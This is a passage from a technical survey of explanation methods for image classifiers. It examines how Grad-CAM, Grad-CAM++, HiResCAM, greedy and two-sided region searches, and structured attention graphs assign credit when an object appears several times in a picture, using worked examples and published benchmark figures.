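With average pooling and a linear head, the logit is the mean of the local logits, so every cell has the same influence on it. If wₖ is the head's weight for feature map k, the gradient is wₖ/N in each of the N cells. Averaging these equal gradients gives the map a weight of wₖ/N. A cell's brightness is then its local logit minus the constant, divided by N, with negative values set to zero.

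For example, the two-cell grid from the section on pooling had feature vectors (3, 1) and (1, 1), and the class had weights 2 and 1 and constant −1. The gradients are 1 and 0.5 in both cells, so the cells have brightness 3.5 and 1.5. Doubling these and adding the constant gives the local logits, 6 and 2.

Two copies with identical features get the same brightness in the map. Softmax saturation doesn't change this, because it shrinks the gradients by the same factor in every cell, so rescaling the map restores the brightness.

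Equal brightness does not mean the dogs are redundant. In the copy-counting example, the map shows equally bright dogs whether there are two or four, but removing one lowers the confidence far more when there are two.

Copies of an object in a real picture rarely have identical features. If one dog is dimmer on such a network's map, its cells supply weaker evidence for the class. But in transformers, some of the evidence in a dog's cells may come from elsewhere in the picture.

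### The claim about repeated objects

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues argue in *Grad-CAM++* (2017) that Grad-CAM fails to locate objects properly when a class occurs several times in an image. In their hypothetical example, three feature maps on an 80-cell grid respond to different occurrences or parts of the object. The first map is active in 15 cells, the second in 4 and the third in 2. Each map is 1 where it is active and 0 elsewhere, and they assume that the gradients follow the same pattern.

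Averaging the gradients over all 80 cells gives weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. The smallest occurrence is therefore 2/15 (13%) as bright as the largest, although every active cell affects the score equally.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues want each map to have the same weight regardless of its active area. In the example, they divide by the sum of the gradients in each map instead of by 80, which gives all three maps a weight of 1. For real networks they derive a more general rule. It ignores negative gradients and multiplies each positive one by a coefficient α before adding them up. With g for the gradient of the logit in a cell and S for the sum of the feature map's values, the coefficient simplifies to

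α = 1 / (2 + g × S)

A large active area makes S large and α small, which offsets some of the advantage of size.

The evidence on repeated objects consists of sample pictures. In photographs of several dogs, Grad-CAM++ highlights every dog and Grad-CAM does not. Chattopadhyay and colleagues do not report how often each method highlights every instance.

They do measure how well the maps match the boxes around objects in PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs of 20 classes. The score is the marked area inside the boxes, divided by the area of the boxes plus the marked area outside. It depends on how bright a pixel must be to count as marked:

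| Brightness threshold | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ score almost the same when every nonzero pixel counts, so Grad-CAM seems to mark much the same area but more faintly. That fits with some objects fading in its maps. But the score falls both when a map misses one of two dogs and when it covers only the head of a single dog, so it can't show which problem Grad-CAM++ reduces.

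### Which networks and which copies

The argument needs gradients that vary from cell to cell. In networks with average pooling and a linear head, they don't vary across the last grid. Each map in the example would then have a weight of wₖ/80, whatever its active area, and all three occurrences would be equally bright if the head weighted the maps equally. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet among such networks. Chattopadhyay and colleagues ran their main tests on VGG-16, an older network in which the gradients can vary because it passes the unpooled grid through fully connected layers with separate weights for each position.

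The copies must also activate different feature maps, as a dog seen from the front and another seen from the side might. Both Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ multiply every cell in a feature map by the same weight, so two cells with identical features get the same brightness in any network.

Grad-CAM can be misleading because it averages gradients across positions. Suppose a network has one feature map with two cells, each containing a dog with feature value 1, and a fully connected layer gives the left cell a weight of 2 and the right cell a weight of 0. The right dog has no effect on the score, even when the left one is hidden. But the average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM makes both dogs equally bright.

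Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each gradient by the feature value in the same cell, which gives 2 for the left dog and 0 for the right. They prove that this exactly reflects how the score is calculated in networks that end in a single fully connected layer. Neither method has that guarantee in networks with several such layers, including VGG-16.

*Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* ran into the same effect in practice.

 

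That 2024 paper adapts Grad-CAM++ to a model that outlines lesions in brain scans, to find which parts of a scan influenced the outline of one lesion. When each feature map had a single weight, the result could also highlight other lesions. Using a separate weight for each position prevented this.

The three-region example shows how much depends on the rest of the network. Let one feature map respond to the dogs, with values a and b in their cells, and another respond to the lead, with value c in its cell. The table gives the brightness for four cases, scaled so that the brightest region is 1:

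| How the network combines the evidence | Method | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, so that each dog adds 0.3 and the lead 0.4 | Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Smooth either-or rule, equal dogs | Grad-CAM | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Maximum, with b at 0.9 | Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Maximum, with b at 0.9 | HiResCAM | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

Under the smooth either-or rule, the gradient is zero for both dogs, so their feature map gets no weight and neither dog shows up in the activation map. Leave-one-out also gives both dogs no credit. Grad-CAM++ doesn't fix this, because it only reweights the gradients, which are already zero.

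When the score takes the maximum over the two dogs, its gradient is nonzero only at the stronger one. Grad-CAM averages that gradient over the feature map the dogs share, so it highlights the weaker dog too, whereas integrated gradients assigned that dog no credit. Grad-CAM's map is more useful for finding every dog, but it doesn't show that the score responds to the weaker one.

### Is Grad-CAM++ just Grad-CAM without negative gradients?

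In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM with Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) argue that the coefficient α makes little difference in practice. They computed it for VGG-16 on 10,000 photographs and found that it was usually close to 1/2, because g × S was small compared with 2. In one photograph, most values lay between 0.48 and 0.53. A constant coefficient disappears when the map is scaled, which leaves Grad-CAM with negative gradients set to zero. They call this method Grad-CAM+.

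This undoes the remedy in the hypothetical example, where no gradient is negative. The next table applies the published formula to it, first with the example's gradient of 1 and then with a gradient of 0.01, which keeps g × S within the range that Lerma and Lucas observed. Brightness is relative to the largest occurrence:

| Active cells | Grad-CAM | Intended result | Formula, gradient 1 | Formula, gradient 0.01 |
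|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Even with a gradient of 1, the formula doesn't make the occurrences equally bright. With the smaller gradient, it barely improves on Grad-CAM.

Lerma and Lucas also found problems in the derivation. It treats α as a constant when taking derivatives, although α depends on the feature maps. The formula is also unstable because its denominator can come close to zero. Across the 10,000 photographs, α ranged from about −1.4 million to 560,000, and one value that large could let a single feature map dominate the class activation map.

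To compare the methods, they dimmed each of 4,219 photographs according to its map and measured the network's confidence in the dimmed version. With gradients of the logit, average confidence was 24% higher for Grad-CAM++ than for Grad-CAM, and 16% higher for Grad-CAM+ than for Grad-CAM. Confidence was 6% higher for Grad-CAM++ than for Grad-CAM+ with these gradients, and 1% higher with gradients of the confidence. Calling the two "equivalent" is therefore a little strong for the logit version, but most of the gain over Grad-CAM comes from dropping negative gradients.

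An experiment by Chattopadhyay and colleagues is consistent with this. They showed VGG-16 only the highlighted parts of photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007. The model's confidence fell by an average of 19.5% with Grad-CAM++ and 28.5% with Grad-CAM. When they let Grad-CAM++ use negative gradients as well, confidence fell by 32.4%, more than with Grad-CAM.

Dropping negative gradients can make a faint copy brighter even in a network with average pooling. Suppose the "dog" feature has a value of 10 in two cells, and the second dog is behind a fence, which activates another feature with a value of 8. If the head weights these features +1 and −1, the cells supply 10 and 2 units of evidence. Grad-CAM makes the second dog one fifth as bright as the first. Grad-CAM+ drops the fence feature and makes the dogs equally bright, which helps find them but hides that the second contributes much less to the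 logit.

Differences in active area can't affect Grad-CAM's weights at ResNet-50's last grid, yet Grad-CAM++ still did better on that network. On ImageNet, it reduced the average fall in confidence only from 30.4% to 28.9%, compared with a reduction from 46.6% to 36.8% for VGG-16. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the reduction for ResNet-50 was larger, from 20.9% to 16.2%. Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than correcting for active area, probably from dropping negative gradients.

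### Small copies and newer methods

Lv, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-scale discriminative Region Discovery for Weakly-Supervised Object Localization*, found photographs in which Grad-CAM++ still marked only a few of several animals. They attribute this mainly to the last convolutional layer, which responds weakly to small objects. Changing the weights on the feature maps can't restore a response that is missing from the maps themselves. Small objects are a problem in ResNet-50 too, where each cell of the last feature map corresponds to a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels, so a dog 16 pixels wide and high would fill only a quarter of a patch.

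Their method averages only the local peaks of the coefficients in each feature map, so that a large object doesn't outweigh a small one, and adds a map from an earlier layer with a finer grid. On PASCAL VOC 2012, Grad-CAM scored 0.28 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.38. The first change alone reached 0.39, and adding the earlier layer raised the score to 0.43, so most of the improvement over Grad-CAM++ came from the finer grid. Going back one layer further made the maps noisy, and the error in locating ImageNet objects rose from 48.7% to 61.0%.

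A map can match the boxes better and still be less faithful to the network. Draelos and Carin tested a version of ResNet-34 that ends in a single fully connected layer without pooling. Grad-CAM's maps overlapped the objects by 31.8% and HiResCAM's by 29.1%, although only HiResCAM reproduces the network's calculation exactly.

Recent papers still repeat the original claim. *Fusion-CAM* (Dekdegue, Garouani and colleagues, 2026) cites *Grad-CAM++* for the claim that gradient-based maps miss parts of objects, especially when there are several instances. But its main results are on ResNet-50, where the argument about active area doesn't apply to the last grid. *NObSP* (2026) also describes Grad-CAM++ as an improvement for multiple instances. The original sample pictures and the box scores don't establish how often either method misses a copy. That is easier to test with artificial pictures whose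 two patches are equally sufficient by design.

Grad-CAM has also drawn the opposite criticism, that it highlights more than one copy. *EXP-CAM* (2025), which looks for minimal explanations, faults Grad-CAM for a map whose bright area covers two zucchinis in a photograph. The same map would be a success for anyone who wants to see every copy.

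## How do search-based methods divide credit between copies?

Search-based methods test many partly hidden versions of a picture, or adjust a mask, to find a small region or an order of regions that accounts for the prediction. The simplest ones credit only one copy. In the photograph of two zucchinis, for example, a search for the smallest region that keeps the label would probably mark only one. Newer methods also reward a region if hiding it lowers the score. They can credit two copies equally, but they may treat three copies very unequally.

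### Optimising a mask

A mask sets each region's visibility from 0 to 1. Mask optimisation adjusts these values to keep the class score high while showing little of the picture. Extremal perturbations, a method from 2019, fixes how much of the picture the mask may show and searches for the mask of that size that gives the highest class score. Repeating the search for different sizes gives the smallest mask that reaches a chosen score.

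Suppose the regions in the three-region example are equally large:

| Regions the mask may show | Best choice | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a or b | 0.6 |
| 2 | a and c, or b and c | 1.0 |
| 3 | all | 1.0 |

If an image contains two dogs and the classifier outputs "dog" for scores above 0.5, the smallest mask that keeps the label shows only one dog, which can be either one. The second dog appears only when the mask shows the whole image.

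The starting point can then decide which dog appears. Take the smooth score from the section on gradients and let the three visibilities add up to 1. If each region starts at 1/3, the gradient is 0.4 for all three, so the optimiser doesn't move and the score stays at 0.47. This balance is unstable, because each copy's gradient shrinks as the other becomes more visible. If copy a starts slightly more visible than copy b, its gradient is larger and its lead grows. The optimiser ends with copy a fully visible, the other two regions hidden and a score of 0.6. If copy b starts slightly ahead, only b ends up visible. A little random noise in the starting mask is enough to decide which dog the map shows.

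### Greedy ordering

A greedy search starts with everything hidden, uncovers the region that raises the score most, and repeats this until the whole picture is visible. The three-region example takes three steps:

| Step | Gain from a | Gain from b | Gain from c | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | a (tied with b) |
| 2 | | 0 | 0.4 | c |
| 3 | | 0 | | b |

Greedy search gives a credit of 0.6, b 0 and c 0.4. These credits add up to the full score because each gain is measured from the score reached at the previous step. The Shapley value averages over all six orders of a, b and c, but greedy search uses only the order a, c, b, so it favours whichever copy comes first.

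Greedy search works well when the score is *submodular*, meaning that a region's gain never grows as more of the picture becomes visible. The three-region score is submodular because b's gain falls from 0.6 to 0 once a is visible, and no region's gain rises. *Less is More* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1978 theorem about submodular scores that never fall when a region is added. The theorem guarantees that a greedy choice of any number of regions reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score for that number.

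Greedy search therefore handles copies easily, but it has more trouble with regions that raise the score only in combination. Suppose the two halves of a face are worth 0.9 together but nothing separately, and a scarf is worth 0.1. Greedy search picks the scarf first, so its first two regions score 0.1 together, whereas the two halves of the face would have scored 0.9.

### Greedy PIG

As mentioned earlier, Greedy PIG repeats integrated gradients and each time fixes the features with the highest credit by adding them to the baseline. With the smooth score and one region fixed per round, the example runs as follows:

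| Round | Credit for a | Credit for b | Credit for c | Region fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | c |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | | a (tied with b) |
| 3 | | 0 | | b |

The search chooses the cue first, unlike plain greedy search, because integrated gradients has already halved the credit of each copy. Once the search fixes a, b loses all its credit.

Each region keeps the credit from the round that fixed it, so a gets 0.3, b gets 0 and c gets 0.4, for a total of 0.7 instead of 1.0. The missing 0.3 is the credit that b had in the second round and lost when the method fixed a. Greedy PIG does not satisfy completeness in this example, even though each round does.

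Axiotis and colleagues also describe Sequential Gradient, a version that takes less compute because it replaces the integral in each round with one gradient at the current baseline. At the start the gradients are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, so it fixes a, then c, then b, with credits of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which matches the greedy result.

Choosing a feature can remove its copies' credit only in later rounds. In the earlier example with three copies worth 0.9 and a cue worth 0.1, a version that fixed three features per round would select all three copies at once. The image experiments used 100 rounds. If these covered all 150,528 input values, each round would fix about 1,500, and a single round could easily include pixels from both dogs.

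Axiotis and colleagues tested the method on MobileNetV2, a small classifier, with 1,466 ImageNet photographs. They kept only the features with the highest credit, replaced the rest with grey and recorded the confidence in the original class as the number of kept features grew. The table gives the area under the resulting curve of median confidences. It also gives the area for a second curve, which measures how far the probabilities of all classes differ from those for the full picture:

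| Method | Confidence (higher is better) | Difference in class probabilities (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.264 | 2.08 |
| Guided IG | 0.262 | 2.06 |
| Blur IG | 0.190 | 2.08 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over noisy copies of the picture | 0.443 | 1.14 |
| Greedy PIG | 0.849 | 0.67 |

Greedy PIG and integrated gradients both used 2,000 gradient steps, so extra computation doesn't explain Greedy PIG's lead. But Greedy PIG is designed to maximise the first measure, so a good result there is less surprising than it looks.

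A second test placed four photographs in a two-by-two grid and computed an attribution for each class. A result counted as correct if more than half of the 15,000 features with the highest credit lay in the photograph of that class. Greedy PIG succeeded in 83% of cases and integrated gradients in 66%, though the test used only 25 grids. The test shows that Greedy PIG can separate different classes, which is a different task from dividing credit between copies of one class.

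### Rewarding regions in both directions

Plain greedy search overlooks the two halves of the face because neither raises the score alone. Hiding either half from the full picture would reveal its importance at once. LIMA, a method from Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, therefore counts both the score that a set of regions achieves alone and the score lost when the set is hidden. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PhaseWin*, use the same idea in a faster search. If G(X) is the score when only the regions in X are visible, and U is the set of all regions, the objective is

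F(X) = G(X) + G(U) − G(U without X)

This gives 0 + 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 for one half of the face and 0.1 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.2 for the scarf, so the search now starts with the face.

In the three-region example, the cue moves ahead of both copies:

| Step | Region | Rise when shown | Loss when hidden | Gain in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | a | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | b | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

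The search in effect maintains two pictures, one that shows only the chosen regions and one that hides them. Adding copy a to the first picture raises the score by 0.6 because no dog was visible there before. Adding copy b to that picture changes nothing, but hiding it in the second picture lowers the score by 0.6 because it is the last dog left there. The two copies therefore get equal credit, a because it is sufficient and b because it became necessary once a was hidden.

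The gains of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.8 for a, b and c are exactly twice the Shapley values of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. This holds whenever regions interact at most in pairs. Let wᵢ be the score of region i alone and wᵢⱼ the extra score, positive or negative, when i and j are both visible. In the example, w is 0.6 for each copy and the interaction between them is −0.6. If the regions in X have already been chosen, then

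rise when i is shown = wᵢ + sum of wᵢⱼ over all j in X

loss when i is hidden = wᵢ + sum of wᵢⱼ over all other j outside X

gain in F = 2wᵢ + sum of wᵢⱼ over all j other than i

The Shapley value gives each region its own wᵢ plus half of every interaction it takes part in, and the sum is half of this gain. The last line does not depend on the set X, so each region's gain is the same at every step. The search could therefore stop after one scan and sort the regions by gain.

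Gu and colleagues suggest that Shapley methods may dilute the importance of correlated regions. But when regions interact only in pairs, the objective they optimise ranks regions in the same order as Shapley values do. Any advantage their method has over Shapley values must therefore come from interactions among three or more regions, or from sampling error in the estimated Shapley values.

### Why three copies break the pattern

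Suppose a picture has three interchangeable copies and the score is 1 if at least one is visible:

| Copy | Rise when shown | Loss when hidden | Gain in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When the search reaches the second copy, one dog is already visible in the first picture and another remains in the second, so neither picture's score changes. The third copy is the last one left in the second picture, so it gains as much as the first. With ten copies, the first and last would gain 1 each and the other eight would gain nothing. Averaged over all orders, each of the three copies would gain 2/3, again twice its Shapley value, but the search follows only one order.

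The gains fall from 1 to 0 and then return to 1, so F is not submodular, even though G is. In 2024, Chen and colleagues claimed that an objective of this kind was submodular, and they relied on the 63% guarantee. The 2025 paper omits this claim, and Gu and colleagues prove that F can be submodular only in the degenerate case where every region has a fixed gain.

The proof uses the identity F(X) + F(U without X) = 2G(U), which holds because the terms that depend on X cancel. A region therefore adds the same amount to F whether it is added first or last. If F were submodular, a region's gain could never grow as other regions were added before it, so equal first and last gains would mean that the gain never changed. The gain is constant in the two-copy example, but it changes with three copies, so F can't be submodular.

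This argument needs equal weights for showing and hiding. LIMA multiplies the first part by 20 and the second by 5, and adds two terms with very small weights. Leaving out the small terms and using the example's score, its search runs differently:

| Step | Region | Gain with weights 20 and 5 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 12 | 0.48 |
| 2 | c | 10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | b | 3 | 0.12 |

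The order is again a, c, b, and the first copy gets four times as much as the second. The cue would come first only if the weight for hiding were more than half the weight for showing. With these weights, the objective in the three-region example is submodular and not degenerate. It is still not submodular in general, because three interchangeable copies would gain 20, 0 and 5.

One of the small terms penalizes copies directly. It sums the distances, in the network's features, from each chosen region to the most similar other chosen region. If regions a and c are a distance d apart, the pair scores 2d. Adding an exact copy of a lowers the score to d, because a and its copy are at distance zero from each other. In the 2024 version, this term had the same weight as the others, so it could make a second copy rank much lower. LIMA gives it a weight of 0.01, so the penalty is negligible unless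 candidate regions score almost the same on the other terms.

LIMA colours its finished map by a running value rather than by each region's gain. The first region gets a base value, and each later region gets the previous region's value minus the size of the change in the two main terms, which are weighted equally in this example. With a base value of 1 and the order a, c, b, region a gets 1, c gets 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and b gets 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. The two identical dogs, a and b, are therefore the brightest and darkest regions. The rule makes sense when a late region changes the score because it harms the prediction, but it misrepresents a second copy, which changes the score late because it has become necessary.

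### The cost of searching

Ordering n regions greedily takes n(n + 1)/2 tests, because each step tries one region fewer than the last. The two-sided objective needs two pictures per test, one with the chosen regions visible and one with them hidden, so it runs the model about n(n + 1) times. That is 2,550 runs for 50 regions and 10,100 for 100.

LIMA runs the model fewer times by building the order from both ends. Each scan places the region with the highest gain at the front. It then takes the eight regions with the lowest scores in that scan and places at the back the one that adds least to the regions already there. With 49 regions, this takes at most 1,660 runs instead of 2,500. A second copy should rarely end up at the very back, even if it adds little after the first, because the comparison at the back doesn't include the first copy. A second dog therefore still adds more there than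 a piece of background would.

PhaseWin avoids rescoring every region at every step. It scans all remaining regions, accepts the best one and sets aside those that scored nearly as well. It then rescores only a few of these at a time and starts a new scan when their gains become too small. For Grounding DINO, the text-guided detector mentioned earlier, Gu and colleagues counted the average number of runs:

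| Regions | Full greedy search | PhaseWin |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,549 | 537 |
| 64 | 4,133 | 707 |
| 100 | 10,100 | 1,193 |

Doubling the number of regions from 50 to 100 roughly quadruples the computation needed for the full search and slightly more than doubles it for PhaseWin. Gu and colleagues prove that PhaseWin's computation grows linearly if the regions form a fixed number of groups, where the first region from a group brings a large gain and later ones add only a little. Three exact copies violate this assumption however they are grouped, because the last copy brings as much gain as the first. PhaseWin also discards regions whose gain in a scan is a tiny fraction of the best. A second copy with zero gain falls below any such threshold, so the search might discard it before it becomes necessary.

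### How well the orders recover the prediction

The usual tests uncover or hide regions in the order of their credit and average the confidence along the way. A high insertion score means that confidence returns early as regions appear, and a low deletion score means that it collapses early as they disappear. Gu and colleagues ran both tests on 5,000 photographs that ResNet-101 had classified correctly. HSIC, the dependence measure from *Making Sense of Dependence*, and RISE, which averages the output over random masks, were the strongest alternatives to searching:

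| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full greedy search | 0.793 | 0.145 | 1,744 |
| PhaseWin | 0.767 | 0.156 | 908 |
| HSIC | 0.613 | 0.223 | 1,536 |
| RISE | 0.608 | 0.243 | 5,000 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.506 | 0.335 | not reported |

The full search took fewer than 2,550 runs, probably because the segmentation program often produced fewer than 50 regions per picture. Across nine combinations of network and target class, PhaseWin achieved 92.5% of the full search's insertion score with 55% of the runs.

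Search had a larger lead on photographs that the network had misclassified. For the wrong label that ResNet-101 had chosen, the insertion scores were 0.667 for greedy search, 0.631 for PhaseWin and 0.373 for RISE. For the correct label, they were 0.436, 0.387 and 0.146, respectively.

LIMA's 2025 results show a similar pattern. On ResNet-101, its insertion score was 0.654, compared with 0.492 for RISE and 0.506 for the 2024 version. On deletion, where lower is better, integrated gradients scored 0.052, slightly better than LIMA's 0.057. LIMA did clearly worse than HSIC, 0.420 to 0.581, on a third measure of how closely the credit given to a hidden set of regions matches the drop in the score. An ordering of regions can recover the prediction quickly even if the amount of credit each region gets is a poor guide to the effect of hiding it.

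Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Integrated gradients had an insertion score of 0.148 on ResNet-101 in the LIMA paper and 0.506 in the PhaseWin paper. In the PhaseWin paper, Gu and colleagues first combined the method's pixel credits into regions, so that all methods uncovered the same pieces of the image. This probably explains much of the difference and suggests that part of LIMA's lead over pixel-based methods came from showing whole regions instead of scattered pixels.

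These averages cover all kinds of photographs and don't separate out those with several copies of the evidence. They show that search finds enough evidence quickly, but not whether it treats the leftover copy sensibly.

### What decides which copy comes first

When two copies tie exactly, which one gets the credit depends on how the program breaks ties. Many programs take the first region in the list, so listing the other copy first would move the credit to it.

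The direction of the search can also change which copy gets the credit. Greedy search can start from the full picture and repeatedly hide the region whose removal lowers the score least. In the three-region example, hiding a or b leaves the score unchanged, and hiding c lowers it by 0.4. If the program breaks ties by taking the first region in the list, it hides a. Hiding b would then lower the score by 0.6 and hiding c would lower it by 0.4, so the program hides c next and b last. The order of importance is therefore b, c, a, whereas uncovering regions with the same score and tie-breaking rule gave a, c, b.

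Exact ties are rare in photographs, but near-ties have almost the same effect. If a alone gives 0.60, b alone gives 0.59 and both together give 0.60, greedy search credits a with 0.60 and b with nothing, just as integrated gradients does under the maximum rule. A slight change in brightness or a different fill colour for hidden regions could reverse the greedy result.

The two-sided objective can produce ties of its own. Gu and colleagues construct an artificial case with n regions in a row. The score is the number of neighbouring pairs with one region visible and one hidden. Showing a set of regions then gives the same score as hiding it, and the full picture scores 0, so F is 0 for every possible set. A search that takes the regions from left to right never gets a score above 1, although showing every second region would give n − 1. Real classifiers don't behave like this, but the example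 shows that a search guided by F needs F to agree somewhat with the score.

How the image is divided into regions can determine which dog the search selects. Suppose dog b forms one region, while a boundary cuts dog a into two halves worth 0.3 each. In the first step, selecting b gains 0.6 and selecting either half of a gains 0.3, so plain greedy search selects b, even though the whole dogs are equally good evidence. If one region contains both dogs, the map will mark both, and no later step can separate them.

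The 2024 method was especially prone to this problem because it divided the picture into small patches and ranked them with an existing attribution map. The highest-ranked patches formed the first region, the next ones the second, and so on. If the map scored two dogs equally, the first region would probably contain both heads. If it scored one dog higher, the regions would carry that difference into the search. LIMA drops the map and instead forms regions by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour or by using Segment Anything, a program that outlines objects.

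LIMA is less accurate when its regions are outlined objects than when they are based on colour, although outlining seems ideal for copies because each dog can become one region. For a version of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and captions, LIMA's deletion score (lower is better) was 0.093 with colour-based regions and 0.191 with outlined objects. Chen and colleagues explain that the outlines are sometimes too large and include areas that count against the class.

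If the regions are so small that each dog covers several, the search orders fragments instead of dogs. In a classifier that averages local evidence, fragments of either dog may raise the logit by about the same amount, so the top of the order can mix pieces of both. Gu and colleagues found that unstable fragments also explain much of PhaseWin's shortfall. In 27,000 comparisons, the full search led PhaseWin by more than ten percentage points in 13.1% of cases, and these made up 53.7% of its total advantage. In the three most extreme cases, using fewer, larger regions removed most of the gap.

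A greedy search records evidence that its map leaves out. In the three-region example, it measures a gain of 0.6 for region b in the first step and 0 in the second, after it has added region a. This drop shows that b is a copy of a. A map that reports only each region's gain when it is selected omits this information, although the search's measurements are enough to recover it without running the model again.

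## How many separate regions are enough for the same prediction?

Some methods list several small regions, each sufficient for the prediction. If an image shows two dogs and either one is enough, the list includes each dog as a separate entry, whereas a greedy search would highlight only one. The number of entries depends strongly on how much of the classifier's confidence each region must preserve and how much the regions may overlap.

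### Reading a list of alternatives

In the three-region example, either copy (a or b) gives a score of 0.6, and the cue c adds 0.4. The table lists the minimal sets that reach a given score, and the minimal sets that bring the score below it when hidden:

| Score to reach | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal necessary sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | {a}, {b}, {c} | {a, b, c} |
| 0.6 | {a}, {b} | {a, b} |
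| 0.9 | {a, c}, {b, c} | {c}, {a, b} |

At 0.9, both sufficient sets contain c, so c is always required. Swapping a for b turns one set into the other, so the copies are interchangeable.

A map with one number per region can't show this. A score that added 0.3 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.4 for c would have the same Shapley values as the example, but it would reach 0.9 only with all three regions visible.

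If uncovering a region never lowers the score, the sufficient sets determine the necessary sets. Each necessary set is a minimal set that contains at least one region from every sufficient set.

An image can have too many minimal sufficient sets to list them all. In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023) prove that a picture with n pixels can have as many of these sets as there are ways to choose half of the pixels. For a picture divided into 49 patches, that is about 63 trillion. Their example is an all-green picture and a classifier that checks whether at least half of the pixels are green. With four pixels, any two are enough, which gives six sets, but at most two of these can be chosen without overlap. Methods that list alternatives therefore limit overlap, and count two dogs or two patches of fur as separate only if their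 regions overlap little or not at all.

### Structured attention graphs

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divide a picture into a 7-by-7 grid and look for minimal sets of patches that keep at least 90% of the full picture's confidence. They use *beam search*, which works like greedy search but develops several regions at once:

1. Rank the patches with an existing attribution map and start a separate region from each of the top few, for example the top 15.
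2. Extend every region by one patch, trying the 15 highest-ranked patches that it doesn't yet contain.
3. Keep the extended regions with the highest confidence, as many as at the start.
4. Repeat until the regions reach the 90% threshold.

In the three-region example, a search that keeps two candidates at each step might start with {a} and {b}. The possible extensions are {a, b}, which scores 0.6, and {a, c} and {b, c}, which score 1.0 each. The search keeps the last two and finds both alternatives, while a greedy search would follow only one.

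Shitole and colleagues ran the search on VGGNet, an older convolutional network, with photographs from the ImageNet validation set. They report using 50,000 photographs, but *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a summary by the same research group, gives the number as 5,000. Ten patches or fewer (about a fifth of the picture) were sufficient in about 80% of the photographs. When the patches were those ranked highest by Grad-CAM or I-GOS, a mask-optimisation method, ten or fewer were sufficient in only about 50%.

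The next table adds up the shares of photographs with two to five sufficient regions:

| Search | No shared patch | At most one shared patch |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of the ten top-ranked patches | 11% | 13% |
| Beam search with 3 regions | 13% | 26% |
| Beam search with 15 regions | 18% | 31% |

The summary's figure of about 30% of photographs having more than one sufficient region matches the widest search when regions may share one patch. When they may not overlap, the share falls to 18%. In the three-region example, at a threshold of 0.9, {a, c} and {b, c} share the cue, so only one of them would count if overlap were forbidden, and the result would not show that the dogs are interchangeable. Wider searches also find more regions, so all of these shares are lower limits.

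Shitole and colleagues also report an average of about two regions per photograph when regions could not overlap and about five when they could share one patch. These averages are hard to reconcile with their percentages, which show exactly one region in 79% of photographs without overlap and in 59% with one shared patch. The percentages support a more modest conclusion, that most photographs had only one separate region at the 90% threshold and a substantial minority had several.

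### From a list to a graph

A *structured attention graph* displays up to three of the regions, chosen to overlap as little as possible. Below each region, the graph shows what remains after one patch is removed, along with the classifier's confidence for what remains. It continues patch by patch until the confidence falls below 40%. Readers can see which regions are alternatives and which patches each one needs.

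One of the graphs is for a photograph of a seashore that VGGNet had labelled "shopping cart" because of a fence. The fence's reflection was also visible, so the photograph contained something close to a natural pair of copies. The fence alone gave a confidence of 52%, and the fence with its reflection gave more than 83%. The reflection alone was not enough for the label, so it added evidence but could not replace the fence. However, this is only one photograph, and the label was wrong.

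To test whether the graphs help people predict VGGNet's behaviour, Shitole and colleagues showed 60 engineering students two versions of each of ten photographs, with different parts hidden. The students chose the version they thought the network would assign to the original class with more confidence. Guessing would give five correct answers on average. Students with a graph averaged 8.6, compared with 5.4 for those with an I-GOS map and 5.3 for those with a Grad-CAM map.

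In a follow-up with 40 more students, those who saw only the sufficient regions, without the patch-by-patch removals, did significantly worse than those who saw the full graph. The list of alternatives therefore provided only part of the benefit. According to the group's summary, students took 70% longer with the graphs, and the study used photographs with several sufficient regions. The advantage over an ordinary map might be much smaller for photographs with only one such region.

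### Collecting subsets by backward selection

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2021) works with single pixels instead of grid patches. It defines a *sufficient input subset* as a minimal set of pixels that keeps the confidence above a fixed threshold, and finds it in two passes. The first, *backward selection*, is the greedy search described earlier that starts from the full picture. Here it hides individual pixels until none are visible. The second pass uncovers the pixels in reverse order until the confidence reaches the threshold.

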